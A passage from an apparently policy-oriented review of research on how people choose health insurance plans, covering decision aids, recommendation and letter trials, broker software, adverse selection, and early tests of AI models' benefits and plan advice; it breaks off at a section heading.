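Johnson and colleagues think these people misunderstood how a deductible adds to the yearly cost. They gave deductibles and other out-of-pocket costs too much weight compared with premiums, and the calculator reduced this bias without removing it. Medicare members in Abaluck and Gruber's data made the opposite error and gave premiums too much weight. Perhaps people rely on whichever number is easiest to see, though the experiments don't test this. A Part D premium is printed plainly, while the cost of one's own prescriptions takes some work to find.

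The calculator worked much better once people knew what it was for. In the last experiment, everyone got a short lesson on working out the yearly cost, followed by a quiz. The lesson alone helped little, and people who got nothing else overspent by $533 on average. Adding a calculator, with an explanation of what it did, improved people's choices. So did a "smart default", in which the website preselected the cheapest plan and let people change it. With both, average overspending fell to $77, and ordinary shoppers did about as well as the MBA students.

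### Showing what each plan would cost

Samek and Sydnor (2020), in *Impact of Consequence Information on Insurance Choice*, tested a graph that leaves people less of the comparison to do themselves. They divided a person's possible medical bills for the year into ten equally likely groups, from lowest to highest, and plotted each plan's total cost in each group. Each plan is a line, and a plan that strictly dominates the others has the lowest line all the way across.

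In a laboratory experiment, 201 students chose plans for Jamie, a fictional young worker, and earned $2 for every $1,000 Jamie had left at the end of the year. One menu of four plans included a purple plan with an $817 premium and a $1,000 deductible, and a black plan with a $1,957 premium and a $250 deductible. The black plan cost $1,140 more, but its lower deductible could save at most $750. The purple plan was the best of the four, but only 39% of students chose it when they began with an ordinary table of plan features, compared with 93% of those who began with a graph.

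All the students had already seen the likely range of Jamie's bills, so in principle the graph gave them no new information. It saved them from converting a deductible and a coinsurance rate into dollars, which seems to be where many of them went wrong. When Samek and Sydnor also asked the students to do this conversion by hand for two plans, about a third got both answers wrong. These students were around 20 percentage points less likely than the others to find the best plan in menus of six with the table, but did just as well as the others with the graph.

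Samek and Sydnor then asked 692 American adults from a nationally representative panel to make hypothetical choices between ten pairs of plans. The researchers estimated each person's likely bills from their age, sex and health. Everyone saw the table of features. Some also saw the graph, and others saw each plan's expected cost, the kind of figure official websites give. The table below shows the approximate share who chose the plan with the higher deductible.

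| Type of choice | Features only | Features and expected cost | Features and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-deductible plan strictly dominates | 50% | 65% | 76% |
| High-deductible plan has second-order dominance | 53% | 63% | 77% |
| Either plan is reasonable | 27% | 39% | 46% |
| Low-deductible plan is better for many people | 10% | 13% | 19% |

The graph cut the share of strictly dominated choices from 50% to 24%. Showing people a single expected cost was a little over half as effective. That number is useful, but people can't tell from it that the cheaper plan would still be cheaper in a terrible year, which may be what they are worried about.

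The bottom row is less encouraging. With the graph, more people chose the high-deductible plan when it carried much more risk, although Samek and Sydnor had expected fewer to do so. Most of the increase came from healthier people who had little to lose by choosing it, and the graph had no effect on people who could expect to lose over $500. But the share of people whose ten choices best fit a rule of always taking the lowest premium rose from 3% to 10%. Some of them may have looked only at the left or middle of the graph, where low-premium plans tend to do well.

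An aid can therefore replace one rule of thumb with another, such as choosing the cheap plan. People who follow that rule will seem to choose well whenever the cheap plan is best, so a fair test has to include menus where it isn't. Park, Sydnor and Wen (2026), in *How Information Display Affects Health Insurance Decisions*, registered a design for such a test with 2,000 people and four display formats. In some of the choices, the better plan has steadier costs or a smaller chance of a very large bill. The researchers also planned to test separately whether people understand dominance, to see if the displays help those who don't.

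### Recommendations in rural Virginia

A recommendation is easier to use than a graph because people can follow it without comparing anything. Barnes, Hanoch and Rice (2016), in *Can Plan Recommendations Improve the Coverage Decisions of Vulnerable Populations*, tested recommendations with 656 adults in rural southern Virginia. About half had household incomes of $1,200 a month or less. On average, participants answered two of four questions about insurance correctly and scored about 0.5 out of 3 on a test of basic probability.

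Each person chose from two bronze, two silver and two gold plans, or went without insurance, for two imaginary years. They started each year with 10,000 Monopoly dollars, from which the researchers subtracted premiums and medical costs. At the end, people received one real dollar for every 100 Monopoly dollars they had left, averaged over the two years.

In the first year everyone had a 33% chance of an illness costing $2,000. The researchers showed them what each plan would cost in total if they stayed healthy and if they fell ill. A bronze plan was cheapest either way, at $108 and $2,108, but only 42% chose it, even with real money at stake. Some of the errors were trivial, since the next cheapest plan cost just $48 more. Still, clear figures evidently don't help everyone as much as they helped Samek and Sydnor's students.

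In the second year, people who had been ill faced an 80% chance of a $20,000 hospital bill. A gold plan was now their best choice, with an expected cost of $3,605, compared with $5,193 for the cheapest bronze plan. People who had stayed healthy faced the same risk as before and still did best with bronze. The researchers gave some people no advice and randomly assigned the rest to be told that 90% of people with the same risk chose a particular plan, that their doctor recommended it, or that the government did. The plan, bronze or gold, was always the best one for that person's risk.

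Barnes and colleagues found that 53% of people who got a recommendation chose the best plan, compared with 32% of those who didn't. The difference was still 21 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics. The recommendation was worth an average of 311 Monopoly dollars in the second year.

The government's recommendation raised the share choosing the best plan by 24 percentage points, the doctor's by 23 and the message about peers by 16. Barnes and colleagues had expected the doctor's recommendation to be the most persuasive, but the government's was just as effective. The peer message may be weaker, although the margins of error overlap, and it didn't clearly raise participants' earnings. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people who found the choice difficult may have doubted that others like them knew any better. That doubt seems reasonable, because the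 participants themselves had chosen poorly in the first year.

Nearly half of the people who got a correct recommendation didn't choose the best plan. The messages recommending that plan never explained that it had the lowest expected cost, which may have made them easier to dismiss.

### What hypothetical choices can show

Many of these choices cost the participants nothing, so they may not have been trying hard. The experiments that paid people make this less likely to be the full explanation, but the sums were small. A student who picked the black plan over the purple one gave up between $0.78 and $2.28, and only if the researchers drew that choice for payment. People might think harder about losing $1,140. But the employees in the enrolment records were spending their own money and made the same kind of mistake.

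Experiments are good at finding causes. When researchers randomly assign who sees a graph and tell everyone that the plans have the same doctors, a difference in choices between the groups must come from the graph or from chance. But experiments are much worse at predicting how many people would switch plans in real life. Everyone in a survey has to choose a plan, which removes the inattention that keeps many people in their old plans. Experiments also leave out concerns that affect real choices, such as keeping a cancer specialist, having no savings, or suspecting that an employer is promoting the high-deductible plan to save itself money.

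A decision aid can change which plan people intend to choose much more than it changes enrolment. At the Universities of Wisconsin, Sydnor and Park (*Report on Health Plan Choice Study*, 2025) found that their fullest decision aid raised the share of employees who intended to choose a high-deductible plan by 6 percentage points, but raised actual enrolment by only about 2 points.

### Who gains from advice, and who can check it

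People who can't compare plans have the most to gain from a correct recommendation, because they would otherwise be nearly guessing. In Virginia, recommendations helped people with weaker number skills more than others. Samek and Sydnor's graph helped students who had failed the calculation questions choose as well as the rest. But Barnes and colleagues found no extra benefit for people who knew less about insurance, and in Samek and Sydnor's national survey, the extra benefit for less numerate people was too small to be sure of.

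People who can't compare plans will also struggle to notice a wrong recommendation, because noticing it requires the same comparison. They also have little warning that they need to check. Johnson and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. The averages ranged from 6.6 to 7.6, and confidence had almost no relation to whether a person had found the cheapest plan. Paying people made them more confident but no more accurate. In Wisconsin, about 90% of employees were at least somewhat confident that they had the best plan, though Sydnor and Park found that most had given the alternative little or no thought.

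None of the recommendation or default experiments here gave people bad advice, so any estimate of how many would have followed it is partly guesswork. The closest evidence is an earlier experiment with hypothetical choices, described by Barnes and colleagues, in which researchers swapped the marketplace's "Gold" and "Bronze" labels. The labels influenced people's choices even when attached to the wrong plans, and they most easily swayed people with weaker math skills.

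Bad advice would be especially hard to catch if it agreed with what people already believed. In Samek and Sydnor's survey, 53% of those who saw only the table of features chose as if they were looking only for the lowest deductible or out-of-pocket maximum. If an adviser recommended the black plan to them because its $250 deductible would protect them if they got sick, the reason would be true and would probably sound prudent. To see the problem, these people would have to subtract $817 from $1,957 and know to compare the result with $750.

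Showing every plan's yearly cost next to the recommendation would make a bad recommendation easier to spot. Johnson and colleagues got their best results when they combined a preselected plan with a calculator, and they suggest that the figures gave people a reason to accept that plan. The figures could also give people a reason to reject a bad plan, unless the adviser got the figures wrong too.

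## Field trials of calculators, recommendations and broker software

Field trials test whether help choosing a plan still works when people can ignore it and keep the plan they have. Researchers offer the help to a randomly chosen group, leave others with what they would normally get, and compare the plans the two groups end up in.

### Letters that name a cheaper plan, and letters that don't

Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison Friction*, tested whether people would use free cost information if it was mailed to them. In late 2006 they recruited patients aged 65 and over from the University of Wisconsin hospital system who had stand-alone Part D drug plans. They asked what medicines each person took and entered the list into Medicare's Plan Finder. About half the participants, chosen at random, then got a one-page letter with the predicted cost of their current plan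 for 2007, the name and cost of the cheapest plan, the saving from switching and the deadline. A printout gave the costs of the other available plans. The rest got a letter with the address of the Plan Finder website, where they could look up the same figures.

None of this information was hard to get. When Kling and colleagues had people ring Medicare's helpline, staff consistently entered the caller's drugs and identified a low-cost plan. Yet in the researchers' national survey, only 18% of Part D members had ever looked at personalised information when choosing a plan. The researchers call this gap between the availability of information and its use "comparison friction".

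Among the 406 people who completed the follow-up survey, 28% of those who got the personal letter switched plans, compared with 17% of the others. The difference was about 10 percentage points after adjusting for people's characteristics. The letter also cut predicted costs by an average of $103 a year, or roughly 5%, including people who didn't switch. With so few participants, the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from about $30 to $175.

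If the letter had saved money only by causing extra switches, each one would have to have saved about $1,000. The average participant could save only about $530 by moving to the cheapest plan. So either the extra switchers had unusually large savings available, or the letter also improved the plan choices of people who would have switched anyway.

Only 9% of the people who got the letter switched to the plan named in it, compared with 2% of those who didn't get the letter. Another 20% switched to some other plan, compared with 15%, though that difference could be due to chance.

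The $103 is a saving in expected cost, based on the drugs people were taking when they chose. Kling and colleagues later asked participants what they had actually taken during 2007 and recalculated the saving as $137. The standard error was $217, so the true saving could easily have been zero. People's needs change a lot in a year, and one participant in ten paid at least $1,872 more than the Plan Finder had predicted. A trial of this size can show that people chose plans with a lower expected cost, but it is too small to measure what they actually saved.

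*Nudging leads consumers in Colorado to shop but not switch* (Ericson, Kingsdale and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of letters and emails on Colorado's Affordable Care Act marketplace. The trial covered about 15,000 households that the marketplace would otherwise re-enrol automatically for 2016, according to *Improving Consumer Choices on Health Insurance Marketplaces in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. One group got only the marketplace's usual messages. A second also got two letters and two emails saying in general terms that they might save money. A third got the same messages as the second, plus the amount the household could save on its premium.

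Both kinds of message raised the share of households that shopped on the marketplace's website from 25% to about 31%. Neither had a detectable effect on which plans people chose or what premiums they paid, and including a household's own savings figure had no more effect than sending the general reminder. The sample was large enough that a rise in switching like the one in Wisconsin should have been obvious.

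J-PAL suggests that the Colorado letters failed partly because they didn't name a plan. Interested households still had to go to the website and look through more than 60 plans. The trial also left out some of the most price-sensitive customers.

Switching medical plans can also mean changing doctors, which isn't a risk with a drug plan. *Sources of Consumer Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market*, a study of California's marketplace, found that the wish to keep the same doctors and hospitals was the largest cause of inertia, with inattention a close second. People can't learn from a letter about premiums whether they would have to leave their doctor.

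California's marketplace, Covered California, had an easier recommendation to make. MMIT's *Emails, Letters Spur Better Plan Choices Among California Exchange Members* describes the marketplace's randomised trial for 2019, which encouraged low-income customers to choose silver plans with reduced cost sharing. Some had made the mistake of buying gold or platinum plans, which cost them an average of $95 a month more in premiums, according to the trade news site HealthPayerIntelligence.

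The messages reduced these errors by 3.9 percentage points, according to a newsletter from Health Affairs, the journal that published the trial. Email and post together worked better than email alone. The marketplace already knew people's incomes, so it could identify who was in the wrong kind of plan, and many of them could probably have switched without changing insurers or doctors. Even so, the effect was small. AIS Health's *Email ‘Nudges’ Spur Small Increase in Switching to Superior ACA Exchange Plans* (2024) reports a similar result from a later trial in California, where emails moved some people to better plans but the vast majority kept the plans they had.

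### Adding a recommendation to the figures

Kling and colleagues' letter combined cost figures with a named plan, so their trial can't separate the effects of the two. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, designed a trial that could separate them. They worked with the Palo Alto Medical Foundation, a large group of doctors in California, during the enrolment period for 2017. Participants were patients aged 66 to 85 with stand-alone Part D plans, and each could choose from 22 plans.

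The researchers built software that imported a person's prescriptions from their medical records, so nobody had to type in a list of drugs. It then showed every plan's estimated total cost for that person and its star rating, which is Medicare's measure of quality on a scale of one to five. They randomly assigned 1,185 people to three groups:

- The information group (391 people) saw the costs and star ratings.
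- The recommendation group (410 people) saw the same figures plus an "expert score" out of 100 for each plan, and the software marked the three highest-scoring plans as recommended.
- The control group (384 people) got a reminder about the enrolment period and links to public resources such as Medicare's Plan Finder.

The expert score combined the cost and star rating already on the screen, so it added only a judgement about how to weigh them.

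About 80% of the people offered either version logged in. The recommendation raised switching by 8 percentage points, from 28% in the control group, while information alone raised it by 1 point, which could be due to chance. The recommendation group also cut their expected costs by $94 more than the control group did. The estimated effect of information alone was about half that and could also be due to chance.

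The table compares the effects on everyone who was offered the help, including those who ignored it.

| Trial | Help offered | Effect on switching | Effect on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling and colleagues | Letter with plan costs, naming the cheapest plan | +10 points | −$103 |
| Ericson and colleagues | Letters and emails about possible premium savings | None detected | None detected (premiums only) |
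| Bundorf and colleagues | Software with plan costs and star ratings | +1 point, could be chance | About −$47, could be chance |
| Bundorf and colleagues | The same software with recommendations | +8 points | −$94 |

Only the interventions that named particular plans clearly changed people's choices. But the evidence that a recommendation does more than information is weaker than this suggests. In Bundorf and colleagues' trial, the difference in switching between the two versions of the software was only marginally significant. The information group also saw the plans ranked by expert score, so it too received a kind of recommendation.

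Effort probably explains part of the pattern. In Wisconsin and Palo Alto, the researchers or their software had already done the calculations, so anyone who was persuaded only had to enrol in another plan. In Colorado, people still had to do most of the work themselves. But effort doesn't always put people off. People in the recommendation group were 8 percentage points more likely than the control group to spend over an hour on the choice, and more of them were very satisfied with the process. Perhaps people don't mind spending time on a decision when they can see they are making progress.

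Trust may matter too, but none of these trials varied who sent the advice. The Virginia experiment did, and people followed advice from the government and from their doctor about equally. The Wisconsin and Palo Alto participants had volunteered for a study about choosing a plan. The Colorado households were simply due for renewal, so they were probably closer to the people who most need help and least often look for it.

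### Learning about a plan, and changing what matters

If the expert score contained no new facts, why would it change anyone's choice? Bundorf and colleagues think that advice can work in two ways, which they call learning and interpretation. They describe the value of plan j to person i as:

u(i, j) = β(i) × φ(i, j) + ε(i, j)

Here φ stands for the plan's features, such as its yearly cost and star rating, β for how much each feature matters to the person, and ε for everything else. People may be wrong about φ, for example because they don't know what a plan charges for their heart medicine, and correcting this is called learning. They may also be unsure about β, because they don't know how many dollars a better star rating should be worth to them, and advice that changes β is called interpretation.

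Comparing the three groups tests whether people were wrong about plan features (φ) and whether they knew how much each feature mattered to them (β). The information group got facts about the features but no explicit advice on how to weigh them. If its choices imply different weights from the control group's, people must have been wrong about some of the features. The recommendation group got the same facts plus the expert's view of the weights, which would have made no further difference if people had already known their own. Bundorf and colleagues found differences between the control and information groups and between the information and recommendation groups, though all three had valued plan features alike before the trial.

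The published version, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (2024), reports that people who got the recommendation were willing to pay 37% less for an extra star, and 14% less for the most popular brand, than people who got information alone.

For example, suppose one plan costs $500 more than another and has one more star. In the earlier version of the paper, an extra star was worth about $740 to someone in the information group, so that person would take the more expensive plan. If a recommendation cuts that value by 37%, to about $466, the same person takes the cheaper plan without having learned anything new about either one.

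Another possible explanation is that some people pick the plan marked "recommended" to save time, without changing their opinion of star ratings. Bundorf and colleagues infer the weights in their model from people's choices, so they can't distinguish these people from those who changed their minds.

Whoever writes the formula influences what people choose. Bundorf and colleagues simulated choices for everyone they had invited, using the weights from each of the three groups, and compared the results with the plan that had the highest expert score. All four methods picked the same plan for only 24% of people. The expert score in this trial was an honest attempt to help, but a seller could use the same method to make an expensive plan look sensible without saying anything false, a concern Bundorf and colleagues also raise.

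They also warn against the alternative of learning the weights from what similar customers chose. An algorithm trained on the choices of Medicare members who put far too much weight on premiums would repeat their mistake by recommending plans with low premiums but high drug costs.

### Who signs up for advice

Bundorf and colleagues invited 29,451 patients to join their trial and offered each a $50 gift certificate, but only 4% signed up. Those who did were younger and healthier than those who didn't, were more likely to be white and married, and lived in richer neighbourhoods. They were also more likely to have used the medical group's online records: 96% had, compared with 69% of everyone invited. The trial took place in one of the wealthiest and most technically minded parts of the United States, so the researchers regard 4% as an upper limit for take-up among Medicare members in general.

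Many of the people who joined the trial were already shopping for a plan. In the control group, 28% switched plans, against a national rate of about 10%. Participants didn't find out which group they were in until they logged in to the study's website, so Bundorf and colleagues could see which members of the control group had tried to get help. Those who logged in were 21 percentage points more likely to switch than those who didn't, although the site gave them only a reminder and some links. The reminder may have prompted a few of them to switch, but most of the gap is probably because people who log in were already more likely to switch.

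In the randomised comparison, the software with recommendations raised switching by 10 percentage points among people who used it. Simply comparing users with non-users in the recommendation group gives 17 points, because the users were already more likely to switch. Any company that judges its AI assistant by how much better its users do than other customers will overrate it in the same way.

Bundorf and colleagues also estimated how much the software would have helped the people who did not take part, with more troubling results. They first measured how its effect on participants varied with ten characteristics, including age, sex, race, number of prescriptions and use of online records. They used a generalised random forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits people into groups whose responses differ as much as possible and then averages over many such splits. They then predicted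 a response for each of the 29,451 people they had invited.

People who would have responded most to the software were the least likely to sign up. On average, it would have raised switching by 3 to 4 percentage points more among people who stayed out than among those who joined. With the recommendation, it would also have saved them about 10% more. The predicted effects were larger for older people, women and non-white people, and largest for people who rarely or never used the online records.

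The predictions for the thousands of non-users who stayed out of the trial rest on very few people, because only about 50 participants had never used the online records and the researchers had to divide them among three groups. The trial was also too small to rule out that the software works equally well for everyone. But the pattern is believable and fits Kling and colleagues' results. Their letter saved people without a college degree an average of $129, more than it saved graduates, although the difference could be due to chance.

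Some people may have stayed away for good reason, such as finding websites so difficult that the trouble would outweigh the saving. Others may have wrongly assumed that their plan was fine because they had never seen what another would cost. A better online calculator won't help either group if they never open it, and it could widen the gap between those who choose well and those who don't.

An AI assistant that waits for questions will probably attract active shoppers too, though a conversation may put off fewer people than a website with a login and a table of 22 plans. Another option is to contact people first. In *Personalized Telephone Outreach Increased Health Insurance Take-Up For Hard-To-Reach Populations*, Myerson, Tilipman and colleagues studied 79,522 people who had applied to Covered California but hadn't picked a plan. Phone calls from the marketplace's staff got more of them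 to enrol. Getting insured at all is a bigger step than changing plans, but the calls did reach people who had stopped partway through the process.

### Taking bad plans off the menu

Another way to help people who won't use a decision aid is to remove the worst plans before they choose. In *When Less is More*, Abaluck and Gruber (2022) studied this in Oregon, where about 240 school districts chose which of the state's negotiated plans to offer their staff. Their data cover roughly 63,000 employees a year from 2008 to 2012. The average employee could have saved about $600 by moving to a cheaper plan, even though many had only two to four options.

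Until 2012 each district could offer at most four plans. The state then lifted the limit, and the average menu grew from 3.5 plans to 5.4. Abaluck and Gruber estimate that this raised employees' total yearly cost by $157 on average. They compared the same districts over time as their menus changed, rather than running a randomised trial. They looked only at plans from one large insurer, so that differences in networks wouldn't distort the result.

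Abaluck and Gruber found that employees with longer menus chose worse plans because those menus contained more bad plans, not because the length confused them. They estimated how employees chose from menus of each size, then applied each set of habits to the same menus. The habits of employees with seven plans produced losses of $555, almost identical to the $550 for those with two, which suggests that employees used much the same flawed rules whatever the length of the menu.

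Short menus had good results largely because of how district staff chose the plans on them. A plan that cost $1,000 more on average was 10 percentage points less likely to appear on a district's menu. Removing plans at random would not have helped. The result covers only plans from a single insurer, so it doesn't show that a district should drop an expensive plan when no other plan includes a particular hospital.

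Oregon employees who switched plans also tended to choose one listed near their old plan on the benefits spreadsheet, even when another plan would have saved them far more. Abaluck and Gruber call this "approximate inertia" and estimate that it is about half as strong as the tendency to stay in the same plan. In their simulations, well-chosen short menus helped employees more than the best available information did, partly because returning employees who got information would still keep their plan or switch to one listed nearby.

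*Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Abaluck and Gruber as evidence that people won't engage with decision-support software even when it is the default, though it also describes one of the tools in that work as poorly designed.

### Giving the software to the agent

If people won't use the software themselves, the agent they are already talking to could use it for them. Gruber and colleagues studied a private exchange that sells Medicare plans to retirees, with about 800 agents advising them by phone. The exchange introduced a tool from Picwell between 2015 and 2017, and by 2017 its results appeared by default on agents' enrolment screens. The tool, a predictive system rather than a chatbot, estimated what each Medicare Advantage plan would cost a particular customer and scored the plan.

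In 2015, before the exchange had fully built the tool into its system, customers who had an agent's help still ended up in plans that cost an average of $1,260 more than the cheapest option, or 30% of their total costs. People choosing by themselves in other markets overspend by about the same percentage. The agents and their customers were also six to seven times more sensitive to a dollar of premium than to a dollar of expected out-of-pocket spending. Some of the $1,260 may have bought things customers wanted, such as a broader network, and the way insurers pay agents may also have affected the choices.

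By 2017 the choices reflected almost equal weight on premiums and out-of-pocket costs. The available plans had changed since 2015, so Gruber and colleagues modeled what people would have chosen from the 2017 plans if they and their agents had still decided as they did in 2015. Those choices would have been $278 worse on average, and very large mistakes would have been more common. The $278 gain is only about a fifth of the loss in 2015.

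The tool didn't include information about doctors' networks, so agents had to consider those themselves. They seem to have done so, because a plan's network breadth mattered as much to the final choice in 2017 as in 2015. Most insurers' brand names, by contrast, lost nearly all their influence. The exception was Kaiser Permanente, which runs its own hospitals and employs its own doctors, and so offers a different kind of care. Customers stopped choosing Kaiser when it would have been very expensive for them but kept choosing it when they would lose only a little, although an agent who followed the scores blindly would have moved them to another plan in both cases.

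The tool helped the weakest agents most. Before it was introduced, customers of the worst fifth of agents lost twice as much money as customers of the best fifth. The exchange assigned customers to agents at random, so this gap reflects differences between the agents, not between their customers. With the tool, the worst agents improved greatly while the best changed little, and less skilled agents gave better recommendations than the top agents had given without it. Calls had averaged about an hour in 2015 and became roughly 20% shorter for agents at every skill level.

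Customers also seemed happier with plans that scored well. Those who enrolled in a plan the tool didn't recommend were more than twice as likely to switch the following year. Because people who choose such plans may be more likely to switch anyway, Gruber and colleagues also compared customers who had been randomly assigned to different agents. Customers whose agent tended to recommend higher-scoring plans were less likely to leave their plan, which makes it more likely that the better match reduced switching.

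The exchange gave the tool to all its agents, so the main result compares 2015 with 2017 and relies on the model to account for everything else that changed. All four researchers also own stakes in Picwell, which supplied the data and employs one of them. They disclose this, and it doesn't mean the findings are wrong, but an independent trial that gave the tool to randomly chosen agents would be more convincing.

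### What happens if everyone chooses better

All these savings assume that prices stay the same. That is reasonable when 400 people in Wisconsin get a letter, but not if an assistant advises millions. Handel (2013) pointed out that better choices can make adverse selection worse, because sick people move to generous plans and healthy people to lean ones, whereas careless choices leave them mixed together in each plan. Premiums may then rise for generous plans and fall for lean ones.

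Suppose an employer has equal numbers of healthy and sick workers and offers two plans, each priced at the average cost of its members. The lean plan pays $1,000 of a healthy worker's bills and $9,000 of a sick worker's. The generous plan pays $1,500 and $10,000. At first workers choose roughly at random, so both plans have the same mix of members, and the premiums are $5,000 and $5,750. An AI assistant then tells each worker which plan is better for them. The generous plan costs $750 more and is worth an extra $500 to healthy workers and $1,000 to sick ones, so the healthy choose the lean plan and the sick choose the generous one.

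The advice is correct for every worker at those prices. But the next year, the lean plan has only healthy members and its premium falls to $1,000, while the generous plan's rises to $10,000. No sick worker would pay $9,000 for $1,000 of extra coverage, so they all leave, and the generous plan closes. Everyone ends up in the lean plan at $5,000. Compared with the start, workers on average pay $375 less in premiums and $375 more in medical bills, so as a group they save nothing. A sick worker who started in the generous plan is $250 worse off, and everyone has lost the chance to buy better protection.

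This example is extreme because premiums depend entirely on who joins each plan. Such pricing should produce a large effect, especially if plans differ a lot in generosity and people know how much care they will need. If the employer kept the difference in premiums at $750 and spread the rest of the cost across both plans, the healthy and the sick would stay in the plans that suit them. The marketplaces' pricing rules work similarly. Medicare also pays Medicare Advantage insurers more for sicker members, so the effect should be smaller there if those payments are accurate.

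Gruber and colleagues, including Handel, found this sorting on the retirees' exchange, where sicker customers sorted more sharply into generous plans with the tool. The researchers say this could increase adverse selection if everyone used such tools. Sharper sorting is the first step in Handel's argument, and it raises premiums only if they are free to adjust.

Better choices could also push prices down. *Sources of Consumer Inertia* points out the risk that insurers rely on inertia to keep their members, and insurers that do so would have to compete harder on price if people chose better. Which effect is stronger depends on the market, and none of the trials was large enough to measure either.

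The objection is a reason to be careful about adding up individual savings. Abaluck and Gruber acknowledge that part of what Oregon's employees would save is a transfer from employers or insurers. But a worker who pays $528 for $250 of coverage still gains by switching, and an adviser who kept quiet to hold prices down would make that worker subsidize everyone else.

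## Tests of the advice AI models give

The software in the Palo Alto trial only imported a person's prescriptions, ran a formula and scored 22 plans. An AI assistant has to ask about the person's health, drugs, doctors and income, check which kinds of coverage they can get, look up this year's plans, calculate what each one would cost, rank them and explain the result. At each step it could correct a common human mistake or make one of its own, and early mistakes carry into the later steps. For example, an assistant that wrongly assumes someone will get a tax credit can add up every premium and deductible correctly and still recommend a plan the person can't afford.

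Few published studies test AI models on plan choice. The most direct one, *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025), covers only the ranking step. Gartner's *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) presents a health insurance benchmark, but it tests whether models can predict if an appeal against a refused claim will succeed. The Center for Medicare Advocacy argued in its *AI RFI Statement* (2026), a reply to a federal request for information, that there is no evidence AI tools are ready for decisions this important. That is a fair criticism of the research, though a lack of tests doesn't mean the advice is bad. For several steps, the best evidence comes from other subjects, such as food assistance, saving and choosing a doctor.

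### Asking before answering

People often don't know which facts matter. Someone might ask for a plan with a low deductible without mentioning that they take a $400-a-month drug, which should determine their choice. A good counsellor would ask about medications, but a chatbot that answers straight away has to guess, and will probably give advice suited to an average person.

Vals AI, an AI testing company, measured how much follow-up questions help in its *Public Benefits Bench* (2026). The test covers SNAP, the American food assistance programme, rather than insurance, but SNAP's rules also depend on income and household and vary by state. Vals AI wrote 459 scenarios and scored the models' answers against lists of what a good answer should contain, which SNAP policy experts had validated. In a study published in June 2026, models that could neither look anything up nor ask questions scored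 28% on average. The average rose to 33% with web search, 53% with follow-up questions, and 58% with both.

Asking questions may have helped so much more than web search because a search can't find out how many people live in someone's household. But the "applicant" who answered the questions was also a computer program, and real people can misremember their income, misunderstand the question or give up.

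A randomised trial of medical advice shows that this can make a large difference. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios with help from one of three AI models or from any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified the condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the people who chose their own sources. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, and newer ones may be better at drawing information out of people. But tests with simulated patients had failed to predict the problem, so Vals AI's scores may also be too high for real applicants.

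When a model gives advice without follow-up questions, the advice can also depend on what people write in their requests. For *AI Financial Advice* (2025, revised July 2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write their own requests for advice on spending, saving and investing. They gave the requests to GPT-5.2, used a second model to turn each answer into numbers, and simulated the results of following the advice for life. In the simulations, requests from people with high financial literacy led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than requests from people with low financial literacy. The gap was similar among people who had already used AI for financial guidance and those who hadn't.

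Something similar could easily happen with insurance. People who understand deductibles least are likely to leave out the most information. An assistant could reduce the gap by asking everyone the same basic questions.

Choukhmane and colleagues also added labels such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests. GPT-5.2 recommended more shares when the label said the user was a man. This effect accounted for about a third of the difference between the advice men and women received, and the rest came from differences in what they wrote. The result is harder to apply to health plans, because a person's sex helps to predict their medical bills. Different recommendations for men and women would show bias only if the difference in expected costs did not fully explain them.

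### Checking what people qualify for

Many people don't know what help they can get. As the enrolment records showed, some low-income shoppers buy gold plans when a silver plan would give them better coverage for less. An assistant that asks about income could catch this mistake, as long as it applies the right rules.

In *Can AI help you shop for health insurance?* (2026), a health policy analyst and longtime broker tested Google's AI and ChatGPT with several invented customers. Google's AI said that one of them, a single person in Colorado earning $21,000, was "highly likely" to qualify for a federal subsidy and would also get $80 a month from the state. But a single person in Colorado can get Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, with earnings up to $22,024, and anyone eligible for Medicaid can't get the subsidy. ChatGPT made a similar mistake with a Minnesota resident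 earning $30,000, who should have gone into MinnesotaCare, a state programme for people who earn slightly too much for Medicaid.

The third customer was a family of four earning $100,000. Google's AI correctly concluded that they qualified for a subsidy, but it put the income limit at $132,000. The limit for 2026 coverage is $128,600, because it depends on the previous year's poverty line. The mistake makes no difference to this family, but a family of four earning $130,000 would expect a subsidy and get none. The AI also assumed that the family would pay 9.5% of its income towards a benchmark plan, a rate from 2014. The current rate is 9.96%, so the family would owe $9,960 instead of $9,500, and the answer overstated its subsidy by $460.

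These cases show what can go wrong, but they don't give an error rate, because the writer tried only a few questions and was looking for weaknesses. The site also refers readers to insurance agents, who compete with AI for this work. Still, the mistakes fit what Vals AI found with food assistance, where models generally did worse on recent rule changes and on questions that combined several rules. The Colorado question combines two, Medicaid's income limit and the rule that Medicaid comes first. *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025), from Georgetown's Beeck Center, also reports mixed results from chatbots on SNAP and Medicaid, with wrong answers that often sounded confident.

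Findings like these go out of date quickly. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino compared successive models' answers to a question about SNAP's limit on savings and other assets. An early answer could have put people off applying, although the limit doesn't affect the vast majority of people in 37 states and Washington, D.C. Models from mid-2024 mentioned only vaguely that some states had dropped the limit. The answers from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were far more useful.

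On Vals AI's benchmark, the best score rose from 68% in the June 2026 study to 77% in October, achieved by Claude Opus 5. But newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71%, lower than Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored 57%, compared with 67% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 also averaged 30 minutes per test, longer than most people would wait. Anyone using a model to give plan advice would need to test that particular model and any model that replaces it.

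### Knowing the rules and the plans

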